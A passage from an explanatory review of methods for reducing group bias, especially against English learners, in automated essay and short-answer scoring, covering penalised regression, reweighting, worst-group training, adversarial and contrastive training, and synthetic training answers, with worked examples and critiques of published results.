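The second row uses Kelley's formula, a classical result that Haberman and Qian extended to cases with additional information. The last column shows the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which compares each estimate with giving everyone the average score. *Validation of the StimQ2*, a study of a questionnaire for parents, describes PRMSE as the share of the variation in true scores that the estimate accounts for.

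Combining the two sources is of interest because it improves accuracy. *Prediction of true test scores from observed item scores and ancillary data* (Haberman, Yao and Sinharay, 2015) reports that the GRE's writing score was the sum of human ratings until 2008.

### How the best predictor can be wrong for a group

The weights that are best for all students together may produce scores that are too high or too low on average for particular groups. One reason is that a feature may relate to essay quality differently in different groups. For example, English learners may make more grammatical errors than other students whose essays raters judge equally good, and a formula that gives heavy weight to grammar will then score the English learners too low.

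Another reason is the pull towards the overall average, which makes a formula's scores too high for lower-scoring groups. With the earlier averages of 2.5 for English learners and 3.1 overall, the formula in the second row of the table scores English learners 0.18 points too high. Kelley's paradox is closely related. In a simulation in *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes*, an advantaged and a disadvantaged group had different average true scores among people with observed scores between 48 and 52.

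The two mechanisms can have opposite effects, so a formula may give a lower-scoring group scores that are too low or too high. A method that reduces average error will raise the group's scores in the first case and lower them in the second.

### Adding the penalty

Yao and colleagues choose the weights by a criterion that combines the average squared error with a quadratic measure of subgroup biases. A simple criterion of this kind is

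$$Q = E\big[(\hat T-T)^2\big] + \lambda\sum_g p_g B_g^2, \qquad B_g = E\big[\hat T-T \mid g\big]$$

- E stands for an average over students.
- B_g is the average error in group g. A negative value means that the formula scores the group too low.
- p_g is the group's share of all students.
- λ (lambda) is a number that the developer chooses. At zero the criterion gives ordinary best linear prediction, and larger values make group errors count for more.

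Squaring B_g makes errors in either direction count, and it makes one large group error costlier than several small ones. It also keeps the calculation easy. The average squared error already contains the squared group errors, because each group's average squared error is the variance of its errors, V_g, plus B_g². If every student belongs to exactly one group, the criterion becomes

$$Q = \sum_g p_g\big[V_g + (1+\lambda)\,B_g^2\big]$$

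Ordinary regression therefore already penalizes group errors, but only as much as any other error of the same size. A λ of 9 makes group errors count ten times as much.

Ordinary regression software can fit the rule. For each group, the developer adds one artificial response to the training data, with the group's average features and average human score, and weights it by λ times the number of real responses from that group. This pulls the regression line closer to each group's average.

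Weighting groups by their shares, p_g, still gives a small group little influence on the formula. A developer can increase that influence by using equal weights instead, but the formula then depends more on averages estimated from few students.

### Moving weight away from a misleading feature

An invented example with two features shows the effect of a growing penalty. English learners are a fifth of the students. The first feature measures how well an essay is organised. It equals the true score plus a random error with a variance of 0.4, in both groups. The second measures grammar and is more precise, with an error variance of 0.2, but it is half a point too low for English learners. The formula contains no human rating. To keep the arithmetic short, the two weights must add up to 1:

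$$\hat T = a + (1-w)\,X_{\text{organisation}} + w\,X_{\text{grammar}}$$

The constant a keeps the overall average correct. English learners lose 0.5w points through the grammar feature and everyone gains a fifth of that through the constant, so the average error is −0.4w for English learners and +0.1w for the others. The penalised criterion is then

$$Q = 0.4(1-w)^2 + 0.2w^2 + 0.04(1+\lambda)\,w^2$$

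which is smallest at

$$w = \frac{0.4}{0.6+0.04(1+\lambda)}$$

| λ | Weight on grammar | Average error, English learners | Average error, others | Average squared error, all students | Average squared error, English learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | −0.25 | +0.06 | 0.150 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.20 | +0.05 | 0.160 | 0.190 |
| 9 | 0.40 | −0.16 | +0.04 | 0.182 | 0.202 |
| 24 | 0.25 | −0.10 | +0.03 | 0.240 | 0.248 |
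| Extremely large | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

If an English learner and another student both deserve a 4 and their features contain no random error, the regression rule without a penalty gives the English learner 3.75 and the other student 4.06. With a λ of 24, it gives them 3.90 and 4.03.

A λ of 4 removes a fifth of the group error, raises the overall squared error by only 7%, and makes English learners' scores slightly more accurate. Further reductions raise squared error more, including for English learners. At a λ of 24, their average error falls to 0.10 points, which would just meet the customary limit if human scores had a standard deviation of 1, but their average squared error is about a quarter higher than without a penalty. Removing the average error completely doubles their squared error, because the formula then discards a feature that contains useful information about every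 student, including English learners. A developer choosing λ should therefore check squared error within each group as well as average error.

Some developers would delete the grammar feature. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024), a white paper by measurement specialists, mentions a form of regression that could identify features causing problems for particular groups, so that developers can remove them. In the example, deleting the feature produces the results in the last row of the table. A moderate penalty keeps some of the feature's information.

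Correcting the two groups separately would be more accurate than any row of the table. If the developer could add half a point to English learners' grammar feature, the best weight on grammar would be 0.67, each group's average error would be zero, and the average squared error would be 0.133. Removing the group error without using the group label gives an average squared error of 0.400 in this example.

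Removing group error increases the squared error much less if a human rating is available. By the definition of a true score, ratings have no average error in any group, so a formula can always reduce its group errors by relying more on them. Suppose we add a rating with an error variance of 0.3 to the two features, again with weights that add up to 1. Without a penalty, the rating gets a weight of 0.33, English learners' average error is −0.17, and the average squared error is 0.10. With an extremely large penalty, the rating's weight rises to 0.57 and the group error disappears, but the squared error rises only to 0.17. The method is therefore best suited to tests in which a person reads every response, and less useful for a programme like Texas's, where the engine alone scored most responses.

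### Limits instead of penalties

Instead of adding a penalty, a developer can set a limit on group error and find the most accurate formula within it. For this criterion, the penalty and the limit lead to the same formulas. In the example, a λ of 24 gives the same weights as limiting English learners' average error to 0.10. *Fair Regression* (2019), by Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, presents general methods for regression under such limits, but applies them to different quantities. One limit, statistical parity, is another name for demographic parity. The other, bounded group loss, limits each group's total prediction error, such as its average squared error. In the example, no choice of w brings English learners' squared error below 0.19, and the formula that reaches this minimum still scores them 0.21 points too low on average. Limiting a group's total error therefore protects it against inaccurate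 scores but doesn't guarantee that scores that are too high and too low balance out. The methods work by solving a series of ordinary prediction problems, as does an earlier method for yes-or-no decisions by Agarwal and others. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025), a medical study, says the earlier method allows the use of efficient off-the-shelf software, and notes that the literature on constrained regression for several groups at once is still small.

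### Results on the TOEFL, GRE and Praxis

Yao and colleagues tested penalised best linear prediction on three high-stakes writing assessments: the TOEFL iBT, the GRE's analytical writing test, and Praxis Core, which prospective teachers take in the United States. Tests like these usually set several essay tasks and combine human ratings with computer-measured features, so the researchers predicted a composite true score for writing as a whole. A companion report from ETS, Yao, Haberman and Zhang's *Prediction of Writing True Scores in Automated Scoring of Essays* (2019), gives the full results without the penalty and additional results with it.

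The report's main findings are that machine features improved the prediction of composite true scores and that the penalty suppressed subgroup differences in how the predictions related to true scores. According to the journal article, the method aims to reduce these differences while preserving much of the efficiency of ordinary best linear prediction. Neither publication's abstract gives figures for the remaining group errors or the loss of accuracy, so the abstracts do not show whether the penalised scores would meet a limit such as 0.10 standard deviations.

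The results are still the most direct evidence for any of the regression methods described so far, because they come from real writing tests and use the groups' average errors as the target. But the conditions were favourable, since human ratings were among the predictors and large testing programmes have enough data to estimate group averages well. The findings may not carry over to a single short answer that only a machine scores.

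Operational use is harder to establish. Haberman (2020), in *Application of Best Linear Prediction and Penalized Best Linear Prediction*, examined what ETS should consider before implementing either technique in its testing programmes. The report presents them as general tools for combining information into scores for a task, a section or a whole test, and covers automated scoring of both speech and writing. It shows that ETS planned for the method's use, but not that the company reported scores based on it. Four years later, Bulut and colleagues, two of whom were ETS researchers, wrote only that penalised models "may be used" in programmes that combine human and machine scores.

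ETS seems to handle group errors differently in its current TOEFL scoring. *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the test introduced in January 2026, in which human raters and scoring engines both evaluate the email and discussion tasks. ETS trains the writing engine on human scores, tests its accuracy and fairness for subgroups, and refines and retrains any model that falls short. The manual's account of the engine mentions no penalty for group error. In a sample of 1,914 writing responses, the engine's scores correlated at 0.86 with the average of two human ratings, about the same as the correlation between the two raters (0.85), but these figures cover all test-takers together.

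### Errors that the penalty misses

The developer needs group labels to fit the formula but not to score new students. This avoids some practical problems of group corrections. A student whose label is missing is scored as usual, and a student who stops being classified as an English learner is not scored differently as a result. Wrong or missing labels in the training data can still distort the weights.

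The penalty protects only the groups that the developer includes, and reducing one group's error can increase another's. In the two-feature example, suppose the organisation feature is 0.4 points too low for a small group of students who are not English learners, perhaps because they have a disability that affects planning. Without a penalty, the formula scores them about 0.09 points too low on average. Setting λ to 24 for English learners' errors raises the weight on organisation from 0.375 to 0.75, and the small group's average shortfall grows to about 0.28 points. McCaffrey and colleagues say that no single set of subgroups suits every assessment, so the developer must decide which groups to include for each test.

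The penalty uses average errors, so errors in opposite directions within a group cancel. If a formula scores weak English learners 0.3 points too high and equally many strong ones 0.3 points too low, B_g is zero and the penalty has no effect. The penalty also does not detect shrinkage towards each group's average, which causes no average error but gives equally good essays from different groups different scores.

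A penalty can even create this pattern. A formula may score English learners too high on average because it pulls everyone's score towards the overall average. The regression can reduce this error by giving the human rating more weight, but it can also do so by giving weight to features that reveal who is an English learner, even if they add nothing to the measurement of quality. The formula would then lower English learners' average score to the right level by scoring equally good essays differently.

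Finally, a linear formula may contain no feature that helps reduce group error. Suppose the two groups have the same average true score, no human rating is available, and both features are half a point too low for English learners. Moving weight from one feature to the other does not change the group error. If the weights no longer have to add up to 1, the regression can reduce the group error only by giving both features less weight, and as λ grows, every student's score approaches the overall average. Group error then disappears because the scores no longer distinguish good essays from bad ones. The developer would need a new feature that measures English learners' writing more accurately, or a model that can learn one from the text.

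## Training neural scorers to reduce group differences

A neural network learns its own features from the text, so it may find a better measure of English learners' writing than a developer could design by hand. But ordinary training minimises only the average error, and a small group contributes little to that average. The four main alternatives are to give the small group's essays more weight, minimise error for the group scored least accurately, train the network to remove information about the writer's group from its features, or train it to represent essays with the same score similarly across groups. As with penalised regression, the developer needs group labels for training but not for scoring new students.

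### Giving a group's essays more weight

Reweighting multiplies the error on each essay by a weight before averaging. The usual weights give every group the same total influence:

$$R_w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{n}{G\,n_{g(i)}}$$

Here G is the number of groups and n_g(i) is the number of essays from the group that wrote essay i. If English learners wrote 8.6% of the essays, each of their essays has a weight of 5.8 and every other essay 0.55. In the earlier example, where a model scores English learners half a point too low and can change only a constant, reweighting raises the constant from 0.04 to 0.25.

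Another common weight also depends on the human score y:

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

P(g) is the group's share of all essays, P(y) is the share with score y, and P(g,y) is the share with both. Suppose English learners wrote 10% of the essays, and raters gave high scores to 10% of theirs and 30% of the others. Each high-scoring essay by an English learner has a weight of 2.8, and their other essays have a weight of 0.8 each. High scores now make up 28% of the weight in both groups, so the network no longer reduces its error by pulling English learners' scores towards a lower average. Equally good essays should receive more equal scores, but English learners' scores will be slightly too high on average because the model pulls everyone's scores towards a single average, which is higher than theirs.

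Neither formula has much effect on a network that fits every training essay exactly, because any weight multiplied by an error of zero is zero.

In an early test on school data, Stinar and Bosch's *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models* (2022) applied reweighting and three other corrections to results from Texas's state tests. The models used tables of student records to predict whether a student would pass, and did not score writing. Measures of fairness improved by 22% on average, but accuracy fell sharply. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a student who passed above one who failed (guessing gives 0.5). The sign of the gap shows which group the model favours.

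| Model | Correction | AUC | Gap between groups in predicted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | None | 0.623 | −0.62 |
| Random forest | Reweighting | 0.522 | +0.11 |
| Random forest | Equalised odds | 0.471 | −0.76 |
| Extremely randomised trees | None | 0.623 | −0.69 |
| Extremely randomised trees | Reweighting | 0.518 | +0.08 |
| Logistic regression | None | 0.579 | +0.11 |
| Logistic regression | Reweighting | 0.474 | +0.29 |

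Seven of the twelve corrected models ranked students worse than chance, and the best had an AUC of only 0.528. Random predictions can easily be similar across groups, so most of the improvement in fairness had no practical value. Reweighting also widened the gap between groups for logistic regression.

Another correction edited students' records so that they no longer revealed group membership. The data list at most one characteristic per student, and after editing, some students recorded as female appeared as Asian instead. Stinar and Bosch warn that schools relying on such models could offer help to the wrong students.

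### Minimising the worst group's error

A group's size is a poor guide to how hard its essays are to score. Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), uses the errors themselves. It looks for the parameters θ that make the largest group error as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ R_g(\theta)$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical way to do this. In simplified form, each training step has three parts:

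1. Measure each group's current error, R_g.
2. Multiply the group's weight, q_g, by exp(ηR_g), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network's parameters using the weighted gradient Σ q_g∇R_g.

Suppose English learners and other students each start with a weight of 0.5, and the error is 0.5 for English learners and 0.2 for other students. With η = 1, the weights become 0.57 for English learners and 0.43 for other students. The weight for English learners keeps growing until their error is no longer larger than that of other students.

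Worst-group training compares groups' total error, which includes the unpredictable part of human scores. In the earlier example, the model scores English learners half a point too low, and training can change only a constant, c, added to every score. Suppose unpredictable error adds 0.30 to English learners' average squared error and 0.20 to other students'. The two totals are equal at c = 0.35, which leaves English learners 0.15 points too low and puts the others 0.35 points too high. If we swap the two amounts, c falls to 0.15 and English learners remain 0.35 points too low. Worst-group training can therefore leave most of a group's average error in place because raters are less consistent on another group's essays.

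Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on one language task and two image tasks, telling waterbirds from land birds and recognising hair colour. In the language task, a BERT model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" are common in the contradictory pairs, so a model can learn to rely on them and then fail on pairs that contain them without a contradiction. An essay scorer that treats every grammatical slip as a sign of poor work would fail in a similar way on strong essays by English learners.

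| Task | Accuracy on the worst group: ordinary training | Reweighting | Worst-group training | Average accuracy: ordinary training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

The last row is the most relevant to essay scoring because it involves text and a type of model that researchers use for scoring. Reweighting failed there, while worst-group training raised the worst group's result by 11 percentage points and lowered the overall result by 1.4 points.

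This gain depended on stopping training early. When the language model fit its training data almost perfectly, worst-group training reached only 66.4% on the worst group, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. Every group's training error was close to zero, so the method had little left to correct.

Sagawa and colleagues defined their groups by combining a characteristic with the correct answer. In scoring, one such group would be "English learners whose essays deserve a 6", which may contain hardly any essays. English learners wrote about 13.5% of the essays in ASAP 2.0, the public collection of student essays that Ch'ng and Chua used. *RubricWorld* (2026), a study of language-model graders, lists only 127 sixes among 14,711 training essays from the collection. If English learners wrote 13.5% of those sixes, the group would have about 17 essays, and the real number is probably lower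 because their scores are lower on average. Even the smallest group in the bird data had 56 images. In a group with so few essays, a couple of mistaken human scores could dominate training.

Worst-group training is still in use. In medicine, for example, *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to patients who have had different tests. In automated scoring it remains a proposal, and searches found no published test of it on student writing.

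### Hiding the writer's group

Adversarial training uses two networks. The developer trains one to score essays and the other, the adversary, to predict the writer's group from the scorer's internal representation of the text. The scorer's parameters θ then minimise

$$L_{\text{score}}(\theta)-\alpha\,L_{\text{group}}(\theta,\phi)$$

while the adversary's parameters φ minimise L_group, its error in predicting the group. The minus sign means that the scorer improves on this objective when the adversary does worse. A larger α puts more emphasis on hiding the group and less on scoring accurately.

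Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, attached the adversary to the model's prediction instead of its internal representation. They also changed how the model learns. Let u be the gradient of the model's prediction error and v the gradient of the adversary's error, both with respect to the model's parameters. At each step, the parameters move against

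$$u-\frac{u\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v-\alpha v$$

The middle term removes the part of the ordinary update that lies along the adversary's gradient. Without this term, the model could improve its predictions in a way that also makes the group easier to identify.

The adversary's input determines which kind of fairness the model is trained for. If the adversary receives only the prediction, training pushes the model towards demographic parity, which means the same distribution of scores in every group. Giving the adversary the true answer as well changes the target to equalised odds, which allows the groups' scores to differ as far as the true answers do. Zhang and colleagues used the second version to predict people's income bracket from census data, and the groups' error rates came within about 1% of each other.

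Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial training and reweighting in education and found almost no benefit from either. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, they examined four kinds of neural network that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, using 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions and about 167,000 assessments from the Open University. Their measure, ABROCA, shows how differently a model separates correct from incorrect answers in two groups, and is zero when there is no difference.

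On the mathematics data, ABROCA between poorer students and others ranged from 0.018 to 0.023. Neither method changed ABROCA by more than 0.0015 on either dataset in any model that stayed accurate. The only larger change came from adversarial training, which cut a gender difference from 0.019 to 0.004, but the model's AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711.

The adversaries were no better than chance at identifying a student's group, so the training had hidden the group, but the difference remained. Dang and colleagues suggest that the difference came from poorer data on some groups, which hiding the group cannot fix. However, ABROCA would not change if a model lowered every prediction for one group by the same amount, so the result is weak evidence on whether these methods could correct a scorer that is too harsh on English learners.

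### When language proficiency is the construct

Hiding the group has a cost whenever the groups really differ in what the test measures. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on this cost for yes-or-no decisions. If a model's decisions do not depend on the group, then

$$\text{Err}_0+\text{Err}_1\ \ge\ |p_0-p_1|$$

where Err is the error rate in each group and p is the share of the group whose correct answer is yes. Suppose 30% of other students and 10% of English learners deserve a high score, and the machine gives one to 25% of each group. It must be wrong about at least 5% of the other students and 15% of the English learners, which adds up to the 20-point difference between the groups. No choice of network or training data can avoid this.

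Hiding the group distorts average scores in the same way as aligning the groups' score distributions does. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) analyses the resulting loss of accuracy in models that predict a number without using the group label.

The damage is greatest when the score is meant to measure command of English. ELLIPSE, a public collection of about 6,500 essays by English learners, is a clear example. Its rubric, reproduced in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025), reserves the top score for "native-like facility in the use of language". Raters do not consider whether the essay answers a particular question, according to *Beyond Agreement* (2024).

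A narrow vocabulary, repeated sentence patterns and errors in verb forms help reveal that a writer is an English learner, but this rubric also tells raters to judge these features. A network that discards them can't score the essays properly. On a science test, language that reveals a student's background is mostly irrelevant to the score, so discarding it should do less harm.

Giving the adversary the human score reduces the problem, because the scorer then has to remove only the group information that the human score does not already explain. Suppose a human score is the sum of points for ideas and points for language. Among essays with the same total, English learners may have stronger ideas and weaker language. The network can then keep the total without revealing the group, but it cannot keep the two parts separately. This version could suit a test that reports one overall score, but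 it would damage one that reports language separately. Unlike demographic parity, it does not rule out a perfect scorer. Neither do equal error rates, which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) recommends for this reason.

### Placing equally scored essays close together

Contrastive training keeps information about the group but changes how the network arranges essays internally. The network represents each essay as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Training moves the points for similar essays closer together and those for dissimilar essays further apart. In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, Fan and Yun (2026) count two essays as similar if their human scores are nearly equal and their writers come from different groups. They call the method Contrastive Learning with Matched Essay Pairs (CL-MEP).

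Fan and Yun combined two essay collections. ASAP 2.0 supplied about 21,010 essays by native speakers and 3,276 by English learners, and ELLIPSE supplied about 6,500 more by English learners. They converted all the human scores to a 0-to-1 scale and held back a fifth of the essays for testing. Their scorer was a DeBERTa-v3 model.

They then built about 34,000 triplets from the training essays. Each contains:

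- an anchor essay, A, with human score S;
- a positive essay, P, from the other group, with a score within 0.02 of S;
- a negative essay, N, from either group, with a score at least 0.20 away from S.

Both native speakers' and English learners' essays serve as anchors. For each triplet the loss is

$$L=\max\big(0,\ d(A,P)-d(A,N)+\alpha\big)$$

where d is the distance between two essays' points and α is a margin, which Fan and Yun set to 1. If the positive essay is 1.4 from the anchor and the negative essay is 1.9 away, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the negative essay is at least 1 unit further away than the positive one. After this stage, the researchers added a new output layer and trained it to predict human scores, while allowing small changes to the network's top layers.

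Their main measure compares strong essays, those with a human score above 0.8. It is the average scoring error for native speakers minus the average for English learners, so a positive gap means the machine is harsher on strong English learners than on strong native speakers.

| Training method | QWK | Gap among strong essays | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.103 | – |
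| Reweighting | 0.732 | 0.094 | 8.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.701 | 0.071 | 31.1% |
| Contrastive, without matching by score | 0.739 | 0.081 | 21.4% |
| CL-MEP, anchors from one group only | 0.741 | 0.081 | 21.4% |
| CL-MEP | 0.756 | 0.062 | 39.9% |

CL-MEP produced both the smallest gap and the highest agreement with human raters, but its results depended on the settings. Allowing positive essays to differ by up to 0.05 reduced the gap by only 23.3%, and a margin of 2 lowered QWK to 0.718.

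Fan and Yun argue that ordinary training penalises complex sentences that contain second-language errors, and that CL-MEP corrects this. As evidence, they examined 214 essays by English learners that the ordinary model had scored too low and CL-MEP had raised. These essays averaged 21.8 words per sentence, compared with 16.2 for all English learners. But the 214 essays may be stronger than average, and stronger writers probably use longer sentences. Comparing them with essays that the ordinary model had scored too low and CL-MEP had not raised would test the explanation better.

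### Problems with the comparison

Every native speaker's essay comes from ASAP 2.0, while about two-thirds of the English learners' essays come from ELLIPSE. A difference between the groups may therefore reflect a difference between the collections. The overlap between the groups within ASAP 2.0 is especially small among strong essays. Ch'ng and Chua count only 200 essays with a score of six in that collection. Even if English learners wrote a proportionate share, they would account for 27 of these, with about five in the test set.

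The rubrics also differ. According to *RubricWorld*, ASAP 2.0's raters judge argument, evidence and organisation as well as language. A triplet that pairs a well-argued essay from ASAP 2.0 with a fluent one from ELLIPSE therefore trains the network to treat good argument and good English as equivalent. CL-MEP may have narrowed a difference between the two collections without making the scoring of English learners fairer. Fan and Yun do not report results for ASAP 2.0 alone, which would be more convincing because its raters scored both groups with the same rubric.

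The mixture of collections may also explain why adversarial training lost accuracy. A scorer has to apply one standard to ASAP 2.0 and another to ELLIPSE, and the writer's group helps it tell the collections apart. Hiding the group makes it harder to apply the right standard, so the drop in QWK to 0.701 may overstate how much accuracy would be lost on a test with a single rubric. Fan and Yun cite Yang and colleagues' 2024 audit as further evidence of this loss, but that audit compared existing scoring methods and tested no remedies.

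The reweighting result is doubtful for a different reason. Fan and Yun gave English learners' essays a weight of about 6.5, which is roughly right for ASAP 2.0 alone, but the combined data contain only 2.1 essays by native speakers for each one by an English learner. If they used the same weight for the combined data, English learners' essays had about three-quarters of the total weight, so the modest 8.7% reduction may reflect a poorly chosen weight.

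It is also unclear what the gaps mean in points, because Fan and Yun do not explain how they converted the scores. ASAP 2.0 uses whole points from 1 to 6, and ELLIPSE uses half points from 1 to 5, as *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) sets out. On a simple linear conversion, the gap of 0.103 would be about half a point on ASAP 2.0's scale, and 0.062 would be about 0.3 points. But three of the reported results do not fit that conversion:

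- Scores from the two collections would be within 0.02 of each other only at 0 and 1. Limits of 0.01 and 0.02 would then allow exactly the same pairs, yet the paper reports different reductions for them (34.0% and 39.9%).
- The same essays would lie above 0.80 and above 0.85, but the paper counts 731 and 389.
- The paper counts 1,842 essays above 0.70. A fifth of ASAP 2.0 contains only about 320 essays with a 5 or 6, and a fifth of ELLIPSE contains 1,300 essays in all, so the test set could supply about 1,620 at most.

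Fan and Yun may have averaged ELLIPSE's separate ratings for grammar, vocabulary and other traits. That would give scores in smaller steps and could explain the first two discrepancies. The third would remain unless they counted essays outside the test set or converted scores so that a 4 on ASAP 2.0 falls above 0.70.

Extra training may explain part of the higher QWK. The ordinary model was trained for five passes through the data, while CL-MEP went through the contrastive stage and then eight more passes. Contrastive training without matching by score also raised QWK, to 0.739. The researchers could have isolated the effect of pairing essays across groups by repeating the procedure with positive essays matched by score but drawn from either group.

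CL-MEP's scores were also too low, by about 0.03 on average. If scores are converted linearly, this is 0.15 points on ASAP 2.0's scale, or about 0.14 standard deviations, just inside the customary limit of 0.15 standard deviations for all students. The gap is the difference between the two groups' errors, so lowering all scores equally would not narrow it, but lowering mainly native speakers' scores would. Fan and Yun do not report the average error for each group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from higher scores for strong English learners. They suggest recalibrating the scores afterwards, which could remove the overall shift.

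Fan and Yun repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The gap varied little across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.003 for CL-MEP and 0.005 for ordinary training, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the improvement. Repeating the training does not show how much the result depends on which essays were in the test set. This uncertainty is serious because one group has so few strong essays under the shared rubric.

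Searches found no independent replications from 2025 or 2026 in essay or short-answer scoring. There is also little earlier work to compare with CL-MEP. In June 2026, Ch'ng and Chua knew of only one essay-scoring study that came close to preventing bias during training. That study swapped personal names associated with different ethnic groups in the training essays and found no apparent effect. In the nearest recent study, Wang and colleagues left the training objective unchanged and added synthetic answers in the style of English learners.

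## Adding training data for under-represented students

If a scoring model scores English learners unfairly because it was trained on too few of their answers, the obvious remedy is to train it on more. Developers can do this without changing the training objective, by adjusting the mix of existing answers, copying or rewording the scarce ones, or having a language model write new ones.

### Changing the mix of students

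Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, tested how the mix of students in the training data affects scores. They used 21 short-answer questions from California's eighth-grade science test, which also supplied Wang and colleagues' data. For each question, they trained BERT on four samples of equal size: English learners only, other students only, the natural mix (about 15% English learners), and equal numbers of each. The table gives the median gap between the two groups' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 2.

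| English learners' answers per question | Questions | Human scores | Natural mix | Equal mix | English learners only | Other students only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | 6 | 0.539 | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.521 | 0.549 |
| About 1,000 | 5 | 0.329 | 0.345 | 0.311 | 0.283 | 0.337 |
| About 200 | 10 | 0.490 | 0.466 | 0.373 | 0.143 | 0.431 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the numbers of questions in the top and bottom rows. The numbers here come from its methods section, and they must be right, because the reported p-value of 0.002 for the smallest samples is impossible with only six questions.)

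For the two larger sizes, Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between machine and human gaps, and they concluded that enough data removes the problem. The middle row cannot support this conclusion, because with five questions the smallest p-value their test can produce is 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. For the natural mix, the p-value of 0.188 and the reported ranges imply that the model widened the gap on four of the five questions. The median gap was 0.016 points larger than in the human scores. Wang and colleagues' models, trained on samples of similar size, widened the gap by an average of 0.014 points.

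With the smallest samples, models trained on the equal mix produced a much narrower gap than human raters did, but a narrower gap is not necessarily fairer. Suppose 30% of other students and 10% of English learners deserve the top score, and a model fails to give it to half of the deserving students in each group. The gap in top scores falls from 20 percentage points to 10, but no student benefits. Something similar probably happened with the models trained only on English learners, who seldom receive high scores. These models had a median accuracy of 54%, compared with 76% for those trained on the natural mix. On at least one question their gap was exactly zero, as it would be if a model gave every student the same score. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the narrower gaps could come from lower scores for other students, and they recommend training on the natural mix.

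Schaller, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Automated Essay Scoring*, skewed the training sample by cognitive ability instead of language. They trained several kinds of model on German secondary-school essays, using either the full sample, only students of higher cognitive ability, or only students of lower cognitive ability. According to the abstract, training on the skewed samples led to no bias but very low accuracy for students outside the training sample. This can happen if large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

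### Copying and rewording scarce answers

One way to equalise the groups without collecting more data is to discard answers from the larger group. Oversampling instead copies answers from the smaller group, which has much the same effect as giving them more weight. If a sample has seven top-scoring answers by English learners, adding 20 copies in total makes each answer appear about four times. The copies add no new wording, and the network can memorise the seven answers without learning what they have in common.

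In paraphrasing, a language model rewords the few answers available from under-represented students. Wang and colleagues point out that light rewording produces near-duplicates, while heavy rewording may change the scientific content or replace the student's English with standard English. Either way, all the content still comes from the same few answers.

### How BRIDGE writes new answers

BRIDGE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, draws on two more plentiful sources: high-scoring answers by other students and ordinary answers by English learners. In their notation, a synthetic answer is

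$$x_{\text{syn}} = G\big(C(x_{\text{other}}),\,S(x_{\text{EL}})\big)$$

where C is an answer's scientific content, S is its linguistic style, and G is the language model that combines them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an answer by a student who is not an English learner and to which raters gave the top score of 2.
2. Choose an answer by an English learner as a sample of style.
3. Instruct GPT-4o to express the content of the first answer in the language patterns of the second.
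4. Pass the result to a discriminator, a small model trained to tell real answers from synthetic ones. Keep the answer if the discriminator puts the probability that a student wrote it above 0.6.
5. Label the answer as a top-scoring one by an English learner and add it to the training data.

In an invented example, a student who is not an English learner is asked why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one and writes, "Metal conducts heat away from your hand faster than wood does." A rewritten version might be, "The metal take the heat from hand more fast than the wood." If training includes enough such answers with a score of 2, the model should learn that the missing "s" and the unusual word order do not affect the score.

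### Results on five science questions

Wang and colleagues added 20 synthetic answers per question to training samples of about 1,400. Judging by the totals they report, each sample originally contained between about 5 and 26 top-scoring answers by English learners, so 20 more was a large increase. For comparison, they instead added 20 copies, 20 paraphrases by GPT-4o, or 20 real answers from the pool they had set aside. The table shows the average and standard deviation of bias amplification over ten training runs. Bias amplification here is the number of percentage points by which the model widened the gap in top scores.

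| Question | Nothing added | Copies | Paraphrases | Real answers | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 ± 0.81 | 1.07 ± 0.54 | 0.82 ± 0.94 | 0.25 ± 0.93 | −0.14 ± 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.32 ± 0.39 | 1.21 ± 0.38 | 1.32 ± 0.24 | 0.88 ± 0.72 | 0.97 ± 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.73 ± 0.66 | 0.36 ± 1.11 | 0.75 ± 1.09 | 0.34 ± 1.30 | 0.31 ± 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.56 ± 1.26 | 2.00 ± 0.69 | 2.23 ± 0.69 | 1.70 ± 0.92 | 1.70 ± 0.50 |
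| 5 | 1.35 ± 1.02 | 1.19 ± 0.54 | 1.42 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.43 | 0.50 ± 0.87 |
| Average | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

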